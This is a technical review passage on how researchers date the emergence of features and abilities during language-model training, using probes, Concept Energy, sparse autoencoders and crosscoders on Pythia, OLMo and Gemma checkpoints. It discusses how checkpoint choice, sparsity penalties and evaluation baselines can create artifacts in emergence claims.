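The study tracked a simple ability, predicting which of four frequency classes the next token would fall into. Early in training, a probe did this better than the model's own outputs, and the gap was largest in the run with the slowest readout.

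| Readout's learning rate | Loss at step 128, compared with standard | Outputs catch up with probe by | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of standard | 0.88 higher | step 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Standard | – | step 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Four times standard | 1.20 lower | step 1,024 | 3.369 |

These models differed greatly at step 128, but the difference had almost disappeared by the end of training. Early tests of training methods can therefore favour a method only because its readout develops faster. The readout's internal structure also developed earlier at higher learning rates, according to a feature dictionary fitted to its rows. In a fourth run, halving the warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak) did not change when this structure developed.

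The experiment shows that the readout's learning rate can affect when an ability becomes visible, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a big model. The researchers ran each setting once, and the readout held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Changing the readout's learning rate also changed how the hidden states developed, because the training signal reaches them through the readout. The researchers stopped training while the learning rate was still near its peak, so the final losses are not those of fully trained models.

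He and colleagues expect the problem to matter most early in training. In the Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Large models tend to form induction heads, which help them continue repeated text, around 1% to 2% of the way through. An emergence date from that period may partly reflect when the readout changed.

### When training acts on a concept

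A probe shows that a concept is present at a checkpoint, but not whether training is still shaping it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of the latter, called Concept Energy.

The researchers first train a probe for a concept, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The probe's weights identify the directions in the hidden state that carry the concept. They then calculate the gradient of the next-token loss, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state would affect the loss most. Concept Energy measures how much of the gradient lies along the concept's directions, compared with the amount expected by chance.

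If a concept occupies k directions in a hidden state of d numbers, random directions would capture a share k/d of the squared gradient on average. With π as the share that the concept's directions actually capture,

engagement = log₂(π / (k/d)).

Concept Energy is the engagement for the real concept minus the engagement for a control probe trained on random labels. For example, in a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, a random direction would capture 1/1,024 of the squared gradient. If the concept's direction captures 8/1,024, its engagement is 3. If the control's direction captures 2/1,024, its engagement is 1, so the Concept Energy is 2.

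Wang and colleagues measured this at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They tested 12 concepts: five frequency statistics for words and word sequences, four grammatical properties, and three concepts related to meaning, such as whether a word names a person or a place. For each concept, they compared the timing of the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the timing of the probe's fastest improvement. They treated the two events as simultaneous if they were less than half a checkpoint interval apart.

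In the smaller model, the energy peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts, and the events coincided for the other. In the larger model, it came first for nine. But nearly half of the energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak, and the result depended on how the researchers dated the energy event:

| Date of the energy event | 410M: before / same / after probe's fastest rise | 1B: before / same / after |
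|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy reached | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The first peak is a reasonable choice for finding when training first affects a concept, but it also favours an early date. Under the last definition, the energy event came first for only a third of the concepts.

Wang and colleagues define the probe's fastest improvement as its largest gain per unit of log time, which suits checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This choice can make energy appear to lead, but not to lag, because switching from ordinary to log time doesn't change when a peak occurs, while the steepest rise either stays put or moves later.

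The researchers compared these internal events with behaviour by studying subject–verb agreement in the 410-million-parameter model. The probe improved fastest at step 297, Concept Energy peaked at step 357, and the accuracy of the outputs rose fastest at step 1,414. These step numbers are approximate, because step 1,414 is the midpoint, in log time, between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the other two are averages over layers. By the researchers' rule, the first two events coincided, and both came about two checkpoint intervals before the change in behaviour.

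That lead may overstate how early the model learned the grammar. A classifier given only the last word before the verb was 84.7% accurate on the probe's test sentences. The probe surpassed that only after roughly 1,000 steps, when it reached 93%, which was much closer to when the outputs improved.

### An order that survives changes of seed

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* reports the most consistent order. On hard tasks, an internal change came before the ability for every seed and every accuracy threshold tested. The change is the low point in a measure of roughly how many directions a model's hidden states spread across when it works on a task. If they were spread equally over ten directions, the measure would be 10. In small models trained on tasks such as copying and arithmetic, it fell sharply early in training and then recovered.

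However, the low point came within about the first 1,000 steps for every task, including the hard ones, meaning those that usually took the models thousands of steps to learn. An event that always happens early will precede anything that happens late, whether or not the two are connected. The consistent order is therefore weak evidence that the internal change prepares the model to learn a particular ability.

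In a test on larger models, the number of directions that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model used on a logic task reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. The model still got no answers right at step 10,000 and reached 50% accuracy only at the end of training, at step 143,000. The 410-million-parameter model went through the same fall and recovery, but its accuracy never exceeded 28% and later dropped to 4%. This early pattern therefore gave little indication of when or whether the ability would emerge.

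The order also depends on how the ability is scored. When the study dated an ability to the point where the log-probability of the correct answer had moved a quarter of the way from its initial to its final value, the internal change never came first in any of the five model sizes compared. With a halfway threshold, it came first in every case in the smallest model but in only 22% of cases in the largest. With a 90% threshold, it again came first in every case. The study rejects the two lower thresholds because the models were still getting at most 15% of answers right. That is a good reason not to say they could do the task, but it means the finding concerns reliable performance, not the first signs of progress.

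The same study trained probes to predict the correct output token and compared them with the models just before each ability passed its threshold. In two-digit addition, the smallest model got 43% of answers right, while its probe was 75% accurate. But the model's figure counts whole answers and the probe's counts single tokens. If errors were independent, 75% accuracy per token would give 0.75³, or 42%, on three-digit answers, so these figures don't show that the probe was ahead. The gap is harder to explain this way for copying five symbols, where the model got no answers right and the probe was 81% accurate. With independent errors, that accuracy would give about 35% of whole answers right.

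### Did the model learn it, or did the probe?

The main objection to all this evidence is that a probe is a trained classifier, so it may have learned to solve the task itself from raw input information that the model merely passed along. It may also have found information that the model never uses.

Control tasks address part of this concern. Researchers give each word or other input a random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. Since the labels have no meaning, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with which input. Barez et al. call the difference in accuracy between the two probes selectivity. If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, its selectivity is only 5 points, and most of its success may be memorisation. Wang et al. used selectivity as their measure throughout. He et al. checked their probes with shuffled labels,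 and accuracy on the agreement tasks stayed below 56%.

A probe can also pass a test with shuffled labels and still compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. He and colleagues therefore trained probes at step 0, before the model had learned anything. The probes were already 93% accurate at identifying which of two people in a sentence received an object, and 86% accurate at identifying which of two numbers was larger. A network with random parameters hasn't learned to do either task, but its hidden states still carry information about the input that a probe can learn to use. For instance, the probe can learn a value for each number it is trained on. At the end of the model's training, the number-comparison probe was 100% accurate while the model's outputs were right only 63% of the time, but He and colleagues say this doesn't show that the model had encoded the comparison.

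The agreement result is much more convincing because the step-0 probe was only 60% accurate in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 45% in the smaller one. Probes given only which words were in the prompt also stayed near chance. The hidden states had evidently changed by step 512. Still, training may have made the subject's number easier for a linear classifier to extract without the model using it yet.

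To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to intervene. One method, called amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction w from the hidden state:

new h = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) × w.

A probe along w would now find nothing. If the model also performs worse, it was probably using the information it lost. Another method copies the part of the hidden state along the probe's directions from one input to another. If copying this part from a plural sentence into a singular one makes the model switch from "is" to "are", the model uses that information to choose the verb.

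He et al. ran this kind of intervention on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia at step 1,000, removing eight directions that their feature dictionary had linked to agreement. These directions accounted for at most 1% of the size of the hidden state. Removing them cut the model's accuracy from 78% to 50%, so the model was clearly using something in them.

That result doesn't settle what happened at step 512, because the outputs already showed the ability at step 1,000. During the gap, accuracy is at chance, so removing the information cannot lower it. Researchers would have to look for an effect on other predictions, or on how the model learns later. Barez and colleagues point out further ambiguities. If performance doesn't drop, the model may have a second copy of the information. If it does drop, the removal may have damaged something else. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information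 may be in another layer or in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

He and colleagues recommend reporting a model's own outputs alongside a probe, the probe's accuracy at step 0, and the results of readout swaps. For someone who wants to know what a model can do at a given checkpoint, the relevant date is when the capability appears in its outputs. A developer worried about what the model might do after a little more training has reason to look at the probe as well, though on some tasks the outputs never matched the probe's accuracy.

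## Can a dictionary of internal features show when a feature first appeared?

A probe can date only the concepts that researchers have thought to label, but a feature dictionary needs no labels. An algorithm searches a model's hidden states for recurring directions, and researchers then work out which inputs activate each one. Following thousands of these features through training would show what a model learned and when. But when a feature seems to appear depends on which checkpoints the dictionary covers, how researchers decide that two features are the same, and what the fitting procedure penalises.

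### How a dictionary takes a hidden state apart

The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a hidden state h from a few ingredients. In the version used by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, each feature i has a detector eᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1. The feature's activation is

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where bᵢ is a constant, and the rebuilt hidden state is

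ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … .

A feature might be active on plural nouns, for example, and zero on everything else. Researchers fit the dictionary by minimising

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …),

averaged over many tokens. The first part is the error in rebuilding h. The second part, known as an L1 penalty, makes activations costly, so only a few features are active on any one token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

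A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several checkpoints. It takes the hidden states that all the checkpoints produce for the same token and computes one activation fᵢ from them. Each checkpoint c then has its own direction dᵢ(c) for that feature. The basic loss is

loss = Σ |h(c) − ĥ(c)|² + λ × Σ fᵢ × |dᵢ(c)|,

where the first sum runs over checkpoints and the second over checkpoints and features. The directions can now have any length. If a feature doesn't help to rebuild checkpoint c, the penalty shrinks dᵢ(c) to almost nothing, so researchers treat the length of dᵢ(c) as the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

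Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used probes to test whether a feature's strength at a checkpoint indicates how easily the feature can be read from that checkpoint. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether the feature was active. The probe's error fell as the feature's strength rose, with an average correlation of −0.87, so strength is a reasonable guide. But the activation the probes had to predict comes from all the checkpoints together, including those at the end of training. Adding a later checkpoint to the dictionary can change a feature's measured strength at step 1,000.

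### A feature that only rotates

Researchers have used four designs to follow features through training, and these can give different histories of the same feature. Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns with strength 1 throughout training, but its direction turns by 90 degrees. After it has turned by θ, its strength is sin θ along its final direction and cos θ along its first direction.

| Design | What happens to the rotating feature |
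|---|---|
| Dictionary fitted at the final checkpoint and applied to earlier ones | Seems to appear: strength 0 at first, 0.5 at 30 degrees, 1 at the end |
| Separate dictionaries, with features matched between checkpoints by direction | Persists if the checkpoints are close together; otherwise one feature dies and another is born |
| One dictionary updated from checkpoint to checkpoint | Persists if the updates keep up with the rotation |
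| One dictionary fitted to all checkpoints jointly | Can persist, with strength 1 throughout |

A dictionary fitted at the first checkpoint and applied to later ones would show the opposite of the first row, with the feature fading to half strength at 60 degrees and vanishing by the end. Suppose instead that each checkpoint has its own dictionary, and that two features match if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7, which allows a turn of about 45 degrees. With checkpoints at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, each step is a turn of 30 degrees, so the features match every time and the feature persists. If the checkpoint at 30 degrees is missing, the first step is a turn of 60 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5, so the match fails and a new feature seems to appear.

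Whether the feature persisted depends on what counts as the same feature. The model could distinguish plural nouns throughout, so the feature persisted in the sense that the model still encoded the information. But a later layer that still read along the old direction would no longer pick up that information.

The final-checkpoint design also has a practical problem. Besides using probes that found information in hidden states before it appeared in the outputs, He and colleagues fitted dictionaries to Pythia's readout. A dictionary fitted only to the final checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter model reconstructed that checkpoint well but failed on early ones.

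### Births and deaths between separate dictionaries

When separate dictionaries are compared, some features seem to appear even if the model hasn't changed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted pairs of dictionaries to the same model on the same data, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the detector and the direction. The dictionaries shared 42% of their features for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but only 30% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, where the dictionaries were much larger.

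If the two Pythia dictionaries had come from successive checkpoints, the same rule would have counted 58% of the features as new. A study that reports new features between checkpoints therefore needs to compare their number with the number it would find between two dictionaries fitted to the same checkpoint. Adding seeds reduces the problem only slowly, and with nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so they weren't all noise.

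*Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) matches features by what activates them instead of by direction. It fits separate dictionaries to seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Two features count as the same if their activations across 20,000 tokens correlate at 0.5 or higher, and a feature counts as alive if it activates on at least 0.5% of those tokens. A feature is born at the first checkpoint where it is alive and has no match at the previous checkpoint.

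The study focuses on features that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. The smaller model had 51 such features, and 37 (73%) were already present at step 1,000. The share rose to 86% when features had to last through five checkpoints, and to 100% when they had to last through all six. Stecher and colleagues take this as evidence that the early date doesn't depend on the cut-off.

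But the share increases only because the stricter rules remove features born after step 1,000. Under all three rules, 37 features were born by that step, while the total falls from 51 to 43 to 37. Step 1,000 is the first of the six checkpoints, so a feature present at all six must have been born by then. The original 73% is better evidence, and the corresponding figure for the larger model was 59%.

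The activity cut-off also affects when a feature seems to first appear. More than a third of the 51 features were already weakly active at step 0, when the model's parameters were still random. With a looser cut-off, these features would have counted as present before training began.

The long-lived features are a real example of the rotating feature. At step 1,000, they already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions had almost nothing in common with their final ones. Matching by direction would have recorded these features as disappearing and new ones as appearing. The change of direction mattered to the rest of the network. Putting the step-1,000 directions back into the final version of the smaller model raised its loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features altogether.

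A dictionary's limits can also make many features seem to disappear at once. In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000. Measurements that don't use a dictionary confirm that the layer changed, as its hidden states went from spreading across about 84 directions to about 28. But by the end of training, the dictionary reconstructed this layer so poorly that the model performed worse with the reconstructed hidden states than with a constant average in their place. The drop in active features is therefore good evidence that the layer reorganised, but not that more than 500 features stopped existing.

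### Updating one dictionary through training

Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, starts each checkpoint's dictionary from the one fitted at the previous checkpoint, so every feature keeps its number and doesn't need to be matched. Each later fit also needs less than a twentieth of the usual training.

They examined 256 features in the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Features that respond to a single token, such as "century", were often there from the start. Others began as noise and gradually came to respond to a group of related words. Some switched from one clear meaning to another, and for these the shared number is hard to interpret, because the feature may have changed its meaning or a new feature may have taken the place of an old one in the dictionary.

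To find out whether features form suddenly, Xu and colleagues took the tokens that activated each feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then went back through training and measured

progress = average similarity of these tokens' hidden states − average similarity for random tokens.

For most features, progress rose gradually. But the plot uses a logarithmic step axis, which makes an early rise look more gradual. Choosing the tokens at the final checkpoint also excludes features that existed only earlier, so the measure is better for studying how the final model's features formed than for finding which features the model had at step 1,000.

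Many features' directions kept drifting after their meanings had settled. Two researchers could therefore agree on a feature's history but disagree about when it finished forming, depending on whether they waited for its meaning or its direction to stabilise.

### Fitting all the checkpoints together

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to 32 Pythia checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, using hidden states from a middle layer of the models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Two patterns were common. Some features were present in the randomly initialized network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at various later points. Some of these later features formed abruptly and others gradually, which is a reason to doubt any general claim about how features form.

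Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature counted as present when its strength exceeded 0.3. But 20 of the 32 checkpoints came from before step 10,000, so 60% of the checkpoints does not correspond to 60% of training.

Most directions also changed drastically around step 1,000, and the directions after that step were nearly at right angles to those before it. This is weaker evidence of rotation than the result from Stecher and colleagues, because the measurement covers features that only began to form around that step and had little strength before it. Their early directions may have been little more than noise, and in a space with 768 dimensions, the size of the smaller model's hidden state, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles.

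The order in which features formed was more informative. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a repeated sequence, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features also tended to peak later in the smaller model, but the correlation between peak time and complexity, as scored by a language model, was only 0.31.

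The late date for induction features is surprising, because the Pythia models in Howe's tests could already continue a repeated sequence by roughly step 1,000. The two dates needn't conflict, since Howe measured the ability directly, while Ge and colleagues counted individual features in one layer that met a strict rule for responding to repetition. A model may begin with a crude mechanism and add specialised features later. But using the features to date the ability would overestimate the number of training steps it took to appear by at least a factor of ten.

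The early gap in the dictionary has a similar explanation. The loss falls steeply before step 1,000, although few new features have formed by then. Ge and colleagues found that the model was learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow one another, which their dictionary doesn't represent as new features.

### When a feature starts to matter

A feature can exist for some time before the model uses it for a particular task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured both presence and use. They fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints near the points in training where accuracy on subject–verb agreement or the pattern of hidden states changed most.

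For two checkpoints, their measure of presence is the relative decoder norm,

|dᵢ(2)| / (|dᵢ(1)| + |dᵢ(2)|),

which is near 0 if the feature belongs mainly to the first checkpoint, near 1 if it belongs mainly to the second, and 0.5 if it is equally strong in both. To measure use, they estimated how much setting a feature to zero would shift the model's preference from the correct verb to the wrong one. This is the feature's indirect effect. The relative indirect effect at a checkpoint is the size of the effect there, divided by the sum of its sizes at all the checkpoints in the comparison.

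One comparison used Pythia checkpoints from after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for words containing "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14 at the three checkpoints, so it mattered mostly early on. The shares were 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 for a feature for plural nouns that describe people, and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 for one for prepositions. Overall, detectors for particular word fragments gave way to features for grammatical categories. Much of this happened after 4 billion tokens, when accuracy had already levelled off above 90%. The model therefore already had the ability to handle agreement, and the new features at the last checkpoint show that it had changed how it did so.

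These shares depend on the other checkpoints in the comparison. Suppose a feature's effect is 0 after 128 million tokens, 0.2 after 1 billion, 0.2 after 4 billion and 0.6 after 286 billion. In a comparison of the first three checkpoints, its share at 1 billion tokens is 50%. In a comparison of the last three, it is 20%, although its effect at that checkpoint is the same. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence their conclusions. The underlying effects, before division, don't have this problem, but they still come from a dictionary fitted to a chosen set of checkpoints.

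### Old features that look new

The sparsity penalty can also delay a feature's apparent birth. Suppose a feature acts alone, and its true strengths at five checkpoints are 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. At each checkpoint, a crosscoder with the L1 penalty chooses a fitted strength c that minimises

(true strength − c)² + λ × c.

The best fitted strength is the true strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.4, the fitted strengths are 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6. The feature therefore seems to first appear at the fourth checkpoint, although it was present at the first.

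*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. It also describes a second problem, latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in different models. The L1 penalty does nothing to prevent this. For the rotating feature and two checkpoints, one shared feature of strength 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, each present at only one checkpoint, also have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The dictionary can therefore show either one feature that persisted or one that disappeared and another that emerged.

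Minder and colleagues looked for both problems in Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, by comparing the versions before and after chat training. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version. To test each feature, the researchers calculated how much of it best helped to rebuild the original model's hidden states, and divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. By this test, most of the 3,176 features were not new.

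A different fitting rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It fixes the number of active features across a batch of text instead of penalizing how strongly they activate. One shared feature takes up less of that number than two separate ones, so fitting favors keeping the concept together. However, Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries using a similar rule, TopK, varied more between seeds than those using an L1 penalty. A rule that reduces false novelty may therefore make individual features harder to reproduce.

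The test on Gemma doesn't show how large the error is across checkpoints of a single training run. Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so the error could affect their measure of whether a feature is present. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong features, which avoids shrinking them further. But that penalty is still steep near zero, so a feature that starts out weak may go unrecorded.

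Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to split one concept into several features, because splitting wastes limited space in the dictionary. They found some splitting among very active features, but consider it rare.

### The same model with a later first checkpoint

He and colleagues tested directly whether the choice of checkpoints can change the history of features that a crosscoder finds. Their crosscoders reconstruct the model's readout instead of its hidden states. The dictionary takes each vocabulary token's readout row at 32 checkpoints and finds directions that many tokens share. This method uses only the saved parameters, so the choice of text can't affect the result.

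He et al. sorted the features by how their strength changed during training. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, 24.1% of the features were "early-decaying", meaning strong near the start and clearly weaker later. They then fitted another dictionary to the same model, again with 32 checkpoints but starting at step 256 instead of step 0. The share of early-decaying features fell to 0.02%.

The difference must have come from fitting the dictionary rather than from the sorting rule. When the researchers cut the first dictionary's histories to start at step 256, which changed the period that counted as "early", and sorted them again, 25.4% were still early-decaying. In the original schedule, nine of the 32 checkpoints came from before step 256, the first 0.2% of training, and each counted as much as any later checkpoint. The dictionary probably used many features to reconstruct the nearly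 random readouts of that period.

The test began as a check on a difference between model families. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 had almost no early-decaying features, but its first available checkpoint was at step 150. The Pythia result suggests that the missing earlier checkpoints could explain why OLMo-2 had so few. They don't explain the whole difference, because most OLMo-2 features peaked late, while 91% of the features in the late-starting Pythia dictionary peaked at its first checkpoint.

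Ge and colleagues found features in the random starting network using a schedule with just as heavy a concentration of early checkpoints. Their dictionaries describe hidden states, so the readout test doesn't prove that those features would also vanish if the earliest checkpoints were left out. But it is a good reason to refit the dictionaries that way before treating the features' fading as a fact about the model.

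The sparsity weight λ changes the histories as well. These dictionaries all describe the readout of Pythia with 160 million parameters and have 8,192 features:

| Sparsity weight | Early-decaying | Persistent | Late-emerging | Period of greatest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% | steps 512 to 1,600 |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% | steps 512 to 1,600 |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% | steps 512 to 1,600 |

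A researcher using the first dictionary would conclude that almost nothing lasts through training, while one using the third would conclude that almost everything does. Choosing the dictionary that rebuilds the readout best doesn't show which conclusion is right. In this model, the dictionary with the lowest sparsity weight fits best and has the fewest persistent features, but in the 1-billion-parameter model, making the dictionary larger improves the fit and raises the share of persistent features from 22% to 64%.

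### A period that survived refitting

The last column of the table did not change. To find the period of greatest change, He and colleagues combined six measures, including how much features' strengths changed, how far their directions turned, and how much the set of strongest features changed. The combined score is high only when several kinds of change happen together. They compared it with scores from artificial histories, which they made by shifting each measure's timeline by a different random amount.

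Of the 21 Pythia dictionaries, 20 gave the period from step 512 to about step 1,600, and the other gave the next one, from step 1,000 to about step 3,200. This is strong evidence that the period doesn't depend on the dictionary's size, sparsity or seed. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because 16 of the 21 were fitted to the same 160-million-parameter model. All 21 also used the same 32 checkpoints, so their agreement doesn't show what period another checkpoint schedule would give.

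The result was least certain for the model with 6.9 billion parameters. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis on 400 random resamples of its features, 222 gave the same period and 134 gave steps 9,000 to 28,000.

Measures that use no dictionary also show the largest movement early in training. He and colleagues tracked the ten directions along which the readout rows vary most. These moved furthest between steps 128 and 256 in the two smaller models and between steps 256 and 512 in the largest. Later pairs of checkpoints are thousands of steps apart, yet the directions moved less between them. This peak comes just before the period found with the dictionaries, so both methods show an early reorganisation but differ on its exact timing.

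Groups of directions may be easier to track than single features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that change from seed to seed often lie within a small set of dimensions that recurs across seeds. Two dictionaries can span the same plane with different axes. In that case, researchers might be able to date when the plane first appeared, even though they couldn't reliably date either set of axes.

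Probes on the readout rows also support the early date. He and colleagues tested whether a probe could predict a token's broad category of meaning, such as nouns for animals, from its row. In the 160-million-parameter model, all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000, and for 33 of them the probe's accuracy improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. Token frequency and spelling explained some of the early accuracy but not most of the later accuracy.

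The evidence from OLMo-2 is weaker. Its period of greatest change ran from step 9,000 to 28,000, which is 1% to 3% of the way through its main training stage and similar to the fraction for Pythia. But about 12% of the artificial histories scored at least as high, so the different kinds of change may have coincided by chance. Resampling the features gave the same period in 399 of 400 cases, which shows only that the period didn't depend on a few unusual features.

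## Which baseline makes an ability count as new?

An ability, like an internal feature, can look new because of the checkpoints a researcher compares. Whether an ability counts as new always depends on the baseline, so the same model can have a new ability by one comparison but not by another. Researchers may compare a model's score with blind guessing, with its score when the prompt contains no examples, with the scores of other models that have had the same practice, or with its score before the last stage of training.

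### Guessing and shortcuts

A score above chance is the usual sign that a model has an ability, but some shortcuts also beat chance. On the school math benchmark GSM8K, blind guessing scores close to zero, but Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that always giving the most common answer from the training questions scores 2.6% on the test. Three of their small models scored below 3%, even though their fitted curve placed all three past the point of emergence. Without larger models for comparison, it is hard to tell scores that low from what the shortcut would earn.

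Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because small models tend to favour option A. If A is correct on 30% of the questions in a four-option test, a model that always picks A scores 30%. On 1,000 questions, that is more than three standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. A better baseline is the highest score a model could get without doing the task.

### The same model without examples

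Many of the abilities in the 2022 list were found in few-shot tests, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from such examples without any change to the model's parameters.

Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that many emergent abilities are really in-context learning. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. They separated the effect of examples in the prompt from the effects of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written instructions, and of prompts that encourage step-by-step reasoning. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing, except on Hindu Knowledge, which relies on memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests grammar more than reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that the other abilities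 depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning raises scores without producing genuine reasoning.

Krakauer and colleagues describe this as an argument that larger models get predictably better at using examples and following instructions. A jump on a particular task would then mean that a general skill had reached the level the task requires. The experiment that taught Llama 2 new languages fits this account. According to Berti and colleagues, the version trained without English lost almost all of its in-context learning within 2,000 steps, but the effect on test scores appeared only at around step 3,000.

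Still, one general skill doesn't explain why three-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters but success on the word-meaning test only at 540 billion, so something about each task must also matter. Examples also teach a task and show what form the answer should take. A model that fails without them may be unable to do the task, or the question alone may not make clear what kind of answer is expected.

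Berti and colleagues object that newer models have made these findings out of date, and cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96.4% on GSM8K. That score shows that newer models have the ability, but not where it came from. Developers gave those models a lot of further training after the main stage, so their scores can't show what a larger model would do with neither examples nor that training.

### Models given the same practice

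Models also differ in how much they were trained for the kind of task being tested. Some developers include question-and-answer data in the main training text, and others choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The training data doesn't include the test questions, so this isn't cheating, but it makes scores hard to compare.

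They corrected for it by giving every model the same practice. They took 56 base models (models with no training after the main stage), ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one by continuing its training on a smaller set of relevant examples. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for the academic test MMLU, and about 600,000 math examples for GSM8K.

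To describe the results, they fitted the formula

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N,

where r is the chance level, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point on the log scale at which scores begin to rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. Before fine-tuning, that advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Afterwards it was 0.5 points on both, too small to distinguish from zero.

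The point of emergence moved as well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this on the older models, which had probably had less practice, by testing them at several stages of fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions:

| Practice examples | Training computation at which MMLU scores start to rise | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 80% |
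| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 95% |

With the most practice, the ability appeared in models trained with about one twenty-third of the computation, which is roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 410 million parameters. The last column comes from a separate fit, which uses a straight line with no flat stretch to relate accuracy to the logarithm of computation. By the end of practice, this line fit the results almost perfectly, even though the score was still plain accuracy. GSM8K showed a similar pattern.

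For MMLU, it is more likely that the practice let the models show what they already knew than that it taught them something new. The practice questions contained only about 30 million tokens. Three passes through them would take a 410-million-parameter model about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute used in its original training. A model is unlikely to learn much of the academic knowledge in MMLU from so little training.

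Changing the question format supports this. In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In a "cloze" version, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most probable continuation. The newer models' advantage on MMLU almost disappeared in cloze form. Two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, normally use the cloze form, and newer models had no such advantage on them. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote these benchmarks with lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The newer models were evidently better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not necessarily know more.

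Performance also rose more smoothly with computation on cloze questions. Continuous scores did not remove the MMLU plateau in Du and colleagues' models, and the Brier score did not remove it here. Part of the jump on MMLU therefore seems to come from learning to use lettered options, which every question on the test requires.

The effect of format can be very large. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked factual recall through one model's training. The model became competent at completing a sentence with the right fact by step 70,000, at multiple choice by step 99,000, and at multiple-choice questions with a negation only by step 868,000. Facts also did not transfer reliably between formats. Of the facts that had first appeared in another format, 72% appeared in multiple-choice form by the expected step, but only 32% appeared in sentence-completion form by the expected step.

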